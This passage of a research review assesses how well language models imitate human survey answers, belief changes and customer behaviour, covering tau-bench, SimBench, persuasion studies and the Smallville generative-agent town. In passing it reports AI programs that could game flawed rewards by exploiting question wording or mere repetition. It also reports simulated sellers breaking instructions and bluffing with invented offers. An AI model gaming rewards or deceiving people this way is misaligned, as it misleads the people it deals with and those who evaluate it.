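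The robots also had relatively few unknown properties, and engineers could measure many of them separately. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table. If the block is hard to push, it may be heavy or the table may be rough, and the motion alone won't show which. An engineer can find out by weighing the block. A seller who refuses an offer may dislike the price, distrust the buyer or have a better offer from someone else, and nobody can measure distrust directly the way an engineer can measure weight.

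Companies have large archives of conversations, which can make behaviour inexpensive to measure, but these records are harder to use than recordings of a motor. One standard check on a robot simulator is to replay the commands from a real run and measure how far the simulated robot strays from the real one's path. Replaying a conversation stops making sense once the simulated customer gives a different answer, because the next recorded message responds to something the simulated customer never wrote. Researchers can still compare one reply at a time, but that doesn't show how errors build up. To measure behaviour that the archives lack, a company needs live trials on people, whereas an engineer can send a motor any command.

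When the robot hand dropped the cube, OpenAI's researchers could put the cube back and try again. Bargaining with strangers can also be tested quickly in the real world. Work inside an organization is harder to test because it is slow and can't be restarted from the same point, since a board, for example, will remember a proposal it has rejected.

Supporters of social simulation can reply that *learned* simulators need no equations. The motor network in ANYmal's simulator worked without any, and a language model trained on human writing can likewise imitate replies that nobody knows how to derive from first principles. This is a good answer to the lack of equations, and it also removes the need to name and measure every hidden trait. But the motor network replaced one component, and the mechanics around it were known, while a simulated customer is almost entirely learned. The simulated customer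 is therefore more like a world model, whose errors can build up over a long interaction. The robot results support learned simulators that developers keep correcting with new measurements of the people being imitated, which requires access to those people during development.

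## Language models compared with human survey respondents and experimental subjects

No equation predicts how a person will answer a question, but researchers have records of millions of answers and can put the same questions to a language model. In the basic test, a researcher gives the model a description of a person, such as a 52-year-old nurse from rural Ohio, or the instructions from an experiment, and the model answers as that person might. The researcher repeats this for many people and compares the results with human data. These tests mostly measure distributional fidelity, which is how closely the distribution of the model's answers matches that of human answers. Social scientists run them hoping to make surveys cheaper, but a model that passes could also supply the simulated customers and colleagues that a program would practise on.

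A model can match the average human answer and still be a poor practice partner. Suppose a researcher asks ten owners of the same second-hand television for the lowest price they would accept, then asks ten simulated owners.

| Owners | Lowest acceptable prices ($) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 120, 140, 150, 170, 200, 200, 230, 250, 260, 280 | 200 | 52 |
| Simulated | 190, 190, 195, 195, 200, 200, 205, 205, 210, 210 | 200 | 7 |

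A buyer who values a television at $250 might practise on simulated owners, making one offer to each. In the simulation, an offer of $210 always succeeds and gains the buyer $40, more than any other offer. With real owners, it succeeds six times in ten and gains $24 on average. An offer of $170 would gain more, $32 on average, but every simulated owner refuses it, so the buyer would never learn from practice to make it.

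Real models show the same pattern. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe a game in which players choose numbers. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with human data, but fewer than half explicitly checked the amount of variation, and most of those found less variation than among people.

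### Early claims and objections

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real respondents to American election surveys. The model reproduced many of the links between background and political attitudes in the human data. The researchers called this property algorithmic fidelity, which Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) describes as a measure of how closely a model's links between ideas, attitudes and contexts match those in a population.

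Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of many American demographic groups, even when the researchers told the models to answer as members of those groups. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that ChatGPT's average answers were close to those of people in an election survey, but its answers varied less than people's did. They also changed with the wording of the instructions and from month to month.

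### Simulating particular people

A short list of demographic facts leaves out most of what makes people differ, so the lack of variation may partly reflect a lack of information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also completed surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tests two weeks later, which showed how consistently each person responded.

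The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave the model information about one participant at a time, withheld the answers they were testing, and told it to answer as that person would. The table shows how often different methods matched participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Method | Answers matched |
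|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' data | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details barely helped tell individuals apart, since giving everyone the most common answer worked nearly as well. Using the interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

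The results were different for games that tested generosity, trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants came within 0.21 of their own earlier choices. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most money, which Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. That matters for bargaining, where a seller may turn down a profitable deal because the offer feels insulting.

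Simulated survey answers varied less than real ones, but richer information narrowed the gap. Their standard deviation was 70% of the real one with demographic details and 87% with the interview and surveys. Simulated people were also too consistent from one question to another. The average strength of the correlation between two answers was 0.36 with demographic details and 0.21 with the richer information, compared with 0.12 among the participants. A program that practised on these simulated people could learn to infer too much about a real customer's outlook from one remark.

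Researchers often call a simulation of one particular person a *digital twin*. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that these twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they model. Park and colleagues retested one of the faults that Peng and colleagues described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Twins built from demographic details matched the person they represented 61% of the time, but they matched a simulation given no information about anyone 75% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time and the no-information simulation 64% of the time.

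### Predicting the results of experiments

A persuader needs to know how a message changes people's answers. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a sample of Americans would respond to each version of the material, then used the difference between the simulated responses as the predicted effect.

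*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 draft by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The published study, whose totals differ slightly, also found a strong correlation, and the models were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This ability appeared suddenly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts.

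However, GPT-4 exaggerated the effects. In a commentary on the published study, the economist Steve Bickley puts its estimates at about twice the real size. Park and colleagues found much greater exaggeration in their five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 when simulations were based on demographic details and 4.9 when they were based on interviews and surveys. They measured each effect by dividing the difference between averages by the standard deviation, so too little variation in the simulated responses inflates the result. If the standard deviation was 70% of the real one, as in the survey, this would explain a factor of only about 1.4, and most of the exaggeration would have to come from simulated people reacting too strongly.

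A program can still choose the most effective message if a simulator doubles every effect, because the order of the effects stays the same. But the exaggeration can mislead a company that has to weigh a message's benefits against its costs. Suppose a pushy sales message wins two extra sales per hundred customers, but later complaints cost the company as much as three sales. A simulator that doubles the gain to four makes the message look worthwhile when it actually loses money.

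Choosing among messages with the same aim is also harder than the correlation of 0.85 suggests, because that figure covers experiments on many subjects, some of which produce larger effects than others. A persuader's choice is more like a *megastudy*, a large experiment that tests many interventions against the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, and found lower correlations, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. They also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine, since such predictions could already help a persuader with harmful aims. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts may still rank them.

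Models also have trouble reproducing statistical interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Such interactions matter a lot in negotiation, where a joke may help with a relaxed buyer but ruin the deal with one who has just complained about the price.

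Fine-tuning language models on human data improves their predictions of how people answer. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). On studies left out of training, their best model matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than it had before fine-tuning.

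### Why opinions are easier to simulate than choices

Results from separate studies are difficult to compare, because each uses its own questions and scores. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, put 20 datasets into one format and tested 45 models on them. Their score uses total variation, the same measure of error as in the simulation lemma. If P is the spread of human answers, Q the model's prediction and U an equal share for every option, then

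S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an equal split scores 0. For example, suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three options, and a model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The model's error is 0.2 and the error of an equal split is about 0.27, so the score is 25, even though the model put the options in the right order. (In practice the researchers divide by the average error of an equal split across the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

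The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 on average, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0. Claude's scores varied widely by kind of question. It scored 67.2 on a collection of American opinion questions, 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38.2 on a set of moral dilemmas. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in a much newer model, with different people and real money. Models seem to learn what people say about themselves more readily than what people choose, perhaps because so much of their training text is people stating opinions.

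Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason before answering. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes models too rational to imitate people's quick judgements.

The researchers compared 13 models before and after *instruction tuning*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions helpfully. The tuned models did better by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but worse on the questions that divided people most evenly. Pretraining rewards a model for covering the full range of what people write, while post-training rewards it for finding one good answer. A simulated customer built from an ordinary assistant will therefore tend to give the typical reaction too often.

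Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur to imitate human choices by fine-tuning a Llama model on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. Bowers and colleagues (2025) objected that it lacks the limits of human cognition. For example, a person can hold only a few digits in mind at once, while a language model can repeat hundreds.

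SimBench is a hard test for Centaur because most of the benchmark's questions are unlike laboratory experiments. Centaur scored 8.54, better than the Llama model it started from but only about half the 16.56 scored by the instruction-tuned version of that model. Compared with the instruction-tuned version, Centaur kept more of the variety in answers to divisive questions but gained less on questions with wide agreement. Training on human choices can evidently improve a simulator, but the improvement may not extend far beyond the situations in the training data.

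Simulated people can also give realistic answers to each question without being realistic as a population. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with seven datasets on subjects such as marriage, health and social status, checking single answers, links between answers, and the order of events in people's lives. Given little information about each person, the models reduced the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. A program trained in an office simulator with the same flaw could learn to handle "the ambitious manager" and "the cautious accountant" but fail with a usually cautious manager who takes risks with other people's budgets. Xie and colleagues report early signs that training models on relevant data helps.

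### What improves as models grow

Some of these faults may disappear as models grow, without anyone working on simulation. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, pretrained no new models themselves but tested 85 existing ones with the same design and the same web text for training. The largest training runs used a hundred times as much computing as the smallest. The researchers scored the models on an international survey of values, on Psych-101, and on a study that has followed a group of Americans since 1986. If L is a model's error and C the computing used to train it, their scaling law is

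log L ≈ α + β log C

where β is negative when more computing helps. The law fitted all three tasks well. Computing explained 97% of the variation in error on Psych-101, 88% on the long-running study and 85% on the values survey.

The researchers then used 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to estimate how lower error affects prediction accuracy. In one Psych-101 experiment, where people learn which options give the highest rewards, the best model predicted 72% of choices. Reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much computing. Predicting how someone's life and views will change is much harder. The best model correctly predicted 65% of people's 2019 answers from their earlier ones, and gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing. Even with perfect scaling, the estimated ceiling is 77%.

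At least a third of the Psych-101 experiments showed no reliable benefit from scale. Larger models did not get better at matching people's aversion to risk. They also failed to match how people use experience with one option to judge related ones, as when a buyer who has had one bad supplier becomes suspicious of similar firms. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 to test whether the right data would help. On four of the five experiments where scale had helped least, the larger fine-tuned models still did no better than the smaller ones. On the fifth, which involved differences in how people value future rewards, the larger models did better after fine-tuning, so the earlier failure probably came from a mismatch between the training text and the people in the study.

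Progress also depends on which population is simulated. General ability explained 60% of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians but only 6% for Pakistanis, and it explained more for places whose cities appear often in the training text. The researchers estimate that 83 times as much computing could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. That looks too optimistic because the estimate extends a straight line to zero. This kind of error can't be negative, so the line has to flatten somewhere. With the same slope in the formula above, 83 times the computing would still leave about a third of the error.

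These results cover only pretrained models and multiple-choice answers. The models that developers would use as conversation partners have also had post-training, which tends to make a model's answers less varied. Hu and colleagues included such models and found that they also improved steadily with size. In a comparison of eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94) and much less with scores in competition mathematics (0.48). Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of similar progress in simulating people.

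### Have the models already seen the results?

Language models train on much of the public internet, which includes published surveys and experiments. A model that seems to predict a result may therefore be reproducing it from its training data, a problem known as *contamination*. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may still identify the study after researchers remove names and dates from the question.

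Hu and colleagues argue that SimBench largely avoids the contamination problem because models have to predict how a whole group's answers are distributed. This is only partly reassuring, since polling organisations publish such distributions. Contamination could even explain some of the gap between models' high scores on SimBench's opinion questions and their low scores on its gambles.

A stronger safeguard is to use results that weren't public when the model was trained. Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at experiments that hadn't been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlations remained high. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes another approach, in which GPT-4 wrote new questionnaires and predicted the pattern of answers before anyone had filled them in. Park and colleagues' interviews offer similar protection,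 because a published table of survey results doesn't reveal how a particular interviewee answered. So memory of published results is unlikely to explain most of the models' success, at least with American survey takers.

But new questions can resemble old ones, so a model that has read thousands of personality tests can predict answers to one it hasn't seen. Jessica Hullman, writing in 2025 on a statistics blog, accepts that models may do well at filling gaps in familiar data but doubts that this extends to new situations. Researchers would have to collect human data in new situations anyway to find out whether the simulation worked. This is a serious difficulty for a program in training, which may find strange messages as it optimises. The safeguards show that a model can predict reactions to new messages written by researchers, who mostly write sensible ones, but not how well it predicts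 reactions to strange ones.

### From one answer to a conversation

Nearly all of these tests require a single answer in a situation that a researcher chose. In a conversation, each answer depends on what came before. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined one step of this process in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated each participant, given details of that person's background, personality and familiarity with the topic.

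None of the models could reproduce the participants' initial opinions from those details. They placed too many people near the middle, and the final opinions they generated from these starting points were also wrong. When the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, the final opinions from five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias in either direction. However, large individual errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini's final opinions differed from the participants' by only 0.01 points on average, on a five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. Supplying the real starting opinion also makes the task much easier, since many participants didn't change their minds.

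The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the most convincing comments had practically no relation to those of the people they represented. Some also reacted to wording that made little difference to real participants. Among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants, support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points after they read the comments when the statement on the screen favoured the policy, but by only 0.05 when it opposed the policy. Real participants' support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively. A program that practised persuasion on this simulator could learn to exploit the wording of the question, which would not work on people.

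Pohl and colleagues compared versions of one model family from different stages of post-training and found no general trend in accuracy. This doesn't contradict SimBench's results, because a model can give less varied responses across a population without getting worse at following one person from a known starting point.

Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up in longer exchanges, a problem they call *simulation drift*. Even if a simulation starts with real opinions, its second round starts with opinions the model produced. In the experiment behind *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), people completed three rounds in a row, but the simulation treated each round as a separate case, partly to stop errors in one round from affecting the next. This is a sensible way to study a single step, but it can't show how errors in one round affect later ones.

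The simulation lemma shows roughly how quickly such mistakes could matter. If an equal split among the possible replies had a total variation of 0.3 from what people would do, a model with a SimBench score of 40.8 would have an error of about 0.18. With that error at every turn, the lemma's worst-case limit on the performance gap would exceed 1 by the sixth turn, which would make it useless. Newer models probably score higher, but even with half the error, the limit would exceed 1 by the twelfth turn.

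One-shot tests are still useful for the beginning of a conversation, where they can show how widely buyers' budgets vary or which opening message is likely to be received best. They reveal little about how long someone stays patient or whether an apology repairs the damage from an insulting offer. Correcting the simulator with real opinions at every step, as Pohl and colleagues did for a single step, would limit the drift, but a program practising alone has no access to real opinions in the middle of a conversation.

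## Simulated conversation partners compared with real ones

Researchers can study how a simulated person behaves over a whole conversation by giving a real person the same role and comparing the two. Several teams have done this with the customer-service test described in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

The agent under test is a language model that works for an online shop or an airline. It can look up and change records in a database and must follow written company rules. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The customer model is also instructed to reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and send a stop signal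 once it has met its goal. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer all the information the task required. The reward is 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues had their 451 participants, all living in the United States, play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task. The 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. To compare them, the researchers devised the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

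USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D scores cover style, how customers give information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to errors. Each averages the scores for several habits that a program can count. A habit with a rate of M in the simulator and H among people scores 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. ECE is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, after sorting the tasks by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

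| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
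| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **73.5** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of the 31 simulators. The simulators differed most from people in style. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The simulators also gave too much information too early. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and finished the task in three turns, while the person needed eight.

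Real customers were sometimes unsure because they didn't know something, but GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. In one conversation it wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck. UserLM-8B, by contrast, expressed certainty roughly ten times as often as people did. When an agent opened the wrong booking, a person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking anyway. The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the rest because the researchers counted words such as "instead" and "unacceptable" in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake.

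The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded less often with UserLM-8B and three other small models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but a simulated customer isn't necessarily realistic because it is difficult. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to these models' trouble following the complicated instructions. Some of the models even began the conversation by introducing themselves as the customer-service agent.

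More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. OpenAI's GPT models were the only ones whose index clearly rose with their rank in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information slowly, express uncertainty and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people and showed less emotion than before.

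The comparison also casts doubt on τ-bench's reward. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. A system trained on this reward could therefore learn the wrong behavior even if the simulated customers acted exactly like real ones.

### Newer simulators disagree for different reasons

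More recent models push back readily. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, cut each one off just after the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's view, and had a language model write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which Huang tested on a smaller sample, pushed back more after challenges (43.4%) than after endorsements (23.6%), but both rates were far higher than those of real users.

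Luna's reaction depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 58.1% of endorsements when the endorsed view was judged incorrect and 16.2% when it was judged correct. For real users, the figures were 12.2% and 7.2%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. A program that practised persuasion on Luna could learn to rely too much on being right, because correctness affects people's reactions less than Luna's. The finding needs confirmation because language models did all the labelling and, according to one alternative judge, Luna and people were almost equally sensitive to being challenged.

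### An accurate average can hide large errors

A simulator's accuracy also depends on which people it is supposed to represent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. They chose the tasks so that the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers. With white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, it succeeded 50.6% of the time, but the gap between its success rates with real and simulated customers averaged 11.7 percentage points across levels of difficulty. With Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time and the average gap was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans,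 compared with 13.0 for the speakers of Standard American English.

On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of that difference is probably chance, because the researchers selected those tasks from five runs each, and the agent can fail a task five times through bad luck. Chance is less likely to explain the difference on the tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% of the time with Americans.

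Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Real customers misunderstood things or carried out only part of their instructions. An agent that practises on simulated customers therefore gets less experience of helping someone who is confused. Giving the simulator a typical name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

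### What human data adds

Human conversations seem to improve simulated partners more than instructions do. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with chatbots. One chatbot was helpful, and the other was designed to be confusing and tended to misread requests. The researchers then compared a role-playing simulator with one that saw three similar human conversations at every turn and another fine-tuned on human conversations.

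In the most informative test, the two simulators with human data were given only conversations with the helpful chatbot, then tested with the confusing one. They showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. *ConvApparel*, a shorter account of the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), reports that the role-playing simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. These results are good evidence that human data can improve a simulator's reactions to behaviour outside that data, although the study tried only one kind of bad chatbot.

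All three simulators were still easy to detect. A classifier that the researchers trained on real and simulated conversations was 99% accurate, and even a simple program that counted words and pairs of words reached 92%. A detectable difference may do no harm in training, and Meshi and colleagues leave open how realistic a practice partner has to be. (Later experiments with trained assistants address this directly.)

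The same study shows why a language model's assessment of a simulator is weak evidence. Without special training, the model behind the classifier correctly distinguished real from simulated conversations only 57% of the time. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users a higher average quality score than the human reference conversations (0.851 versus 0.772), partly because its criteria favoured longer conversations.

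*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with WildChat users who wanted help with coding or writing. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, where 0 means no difference. Two samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while the best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best on coding, rarely reproduced terse orders, and it added greetings and thanks that real users left out.

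Fine-tuned simulators did much better here than in Zhou and colleagues' study. HumanLM-opinion nearly tied for first place on coding, though its index of 46.9 on τ-bench was the lowest of the four specialised models. UserLM-8B was the best on writing, but it had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test. The tasks also differ, since a WildChat user has a simple goal and a τ-bench customer has to keep track of several conditions. Fine-tuning may teach a small model how people write but not how to play a complicated role.

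Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation helped a little, reducing the difference on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing simulators helps only if they have different faults, and many of the 24 behaved similarly. Wu and Khatua found a related pattern in replies to Reddit posts in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* Text from GPT-4o-mini was highly predictable to Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, while human replies were much less predictable, and some mocked the original poster. Domain randomization across several language models may therefore cover less human variety than the number of models suggests.

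### Following a change of mind

Someone practising persuasion needs a partner whose beliefs change realistically during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after every message. About half hardly changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then gradually went partway back.

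The researchers built a simulated person around a network of linked beliefs. Someone who comes to think that short videos damage attention, for instance, also becomes more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. After each message from the persuader, the simulator does the following:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and identifies the beliefs each one bears on.
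2. A fixed mathematical rule raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, depending on the strength of the claim and the kind of argument this person responds to, and the change spreads through the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

A language model judging how human the conversations seemed gave the simulator with the belief network 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary role-playing model about 65. Such judges are weak, so a more useful test used a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The ordinary model changed its beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. When six persuaders were ranked by how far they moved the simulator's beliefs, repetition came second with the ordinary model, ahead of four leading language models, but last with the belief network.

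A program rewarded for persuading the ordinary simulator could therefore learn to repeat itself, as the early negotiation bots did. The study doesn't show how people would respond to the same repetition, because its human participants talked only to GPT-5. The belief network's average error in predicting individuals' final beliefs was 0.143, not clearly better than the ordinary simulator's 0.145. The network also leaves out trust and threats to a person's identity.

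### People with something to lose

Most of the real customers in these studies were paid to play a part. A participant told to return a lamp doesn't own the lamp and can't decide halfway through that returning it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a simulator was given everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers wrote that they were busy and then stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price.

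Chen scored messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages were too keen by 0.40 points for people who didn't buy and by 0.09 for those who did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest removed most of the average error but not the difference between the groups, and Chen concludes that better instructions can't fix the problem. The average error is a real fault, but Chen's conclusion is too strong because some difference between the groups is unavoidable. A simulator given only the conversation so far can't determine who will eventually buy, so even a perfect one would seem too keen compared with people who later left and too reluctant compared with those who later bought.

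Researchers have studied bluffing less. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with several small OpenAI models in bargaining over a price. Some simulated sellers revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. But o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people, so language models can bluff. A count of bluffs can't measure whether they bluff when a person would and stop when a person would expect to be caught, which they would also have to do to be useful for practice.

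Researchers have also begun to compare people and models in angry disputes. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compares their language, emotions and strategies. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models given a personality apply it more uniformly than people do, whether they play the buyer or the seller. But a grudge lasts beyond one conversation. A supplier who feels cheated in March may be pleasant in April and put another customer's order first in June. To test whether a simulator can reproduce this behavior, researchers would have to follow the same people through several dealings in which they had something at stake.

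## Societies of simulated agents as models and as training grounds

*Generative-agent societies* are groups of simulated people who share an artificial world and whose words and actions come from a language model. Researchers give these people memories that outlast a single conversation, which a simulated supplier needs in order to hold a grudge from March to June. The societies also contain many people who talk to one another when the learner isn't there, which is necessary for simulating a whole office. Social scientists use these societies to study how real groups behave, and AI developers use them to let programs practise.

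### How Smallville works

The best-known simulated society is Smallville, a cartoon town with 25 residents that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. Each resident starts as a paragraph of text. John Lin's, for example, says that he keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and likes the old couple next door. ChatGPT then writes what each resident does and says, one step at a time. On its own, the model can produce behavior that is inconsistent over time, such as sending a student called Klaus to lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 pm. The researchers added three components to prevent this.

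The first is memory. A program records everything a resident does or sees as a list of plain sentences. The list soon becomes too long for the model to read, so the program scores each entry and shows the model only the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1 after scaling. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry, or about 11% in a day. Importance is the model's rating of the event, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation.

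The second component is reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the last 100 entries and picks three questions that those entries could answer. It then looks up related memories, writes general conclusions, and adds them to the list. With only raw memories, Klaus would choose to spend an hour with the neighbour he passes most often, but with reflections he chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research. A simulated supplier could come to distrust a customer through the same process.

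The third is planning, in which the model outlines a resident's day in five to eight parts, divides those into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan when something happens. A server tracks each resident's location and each object's state, and sends each resident information only about things nearby.

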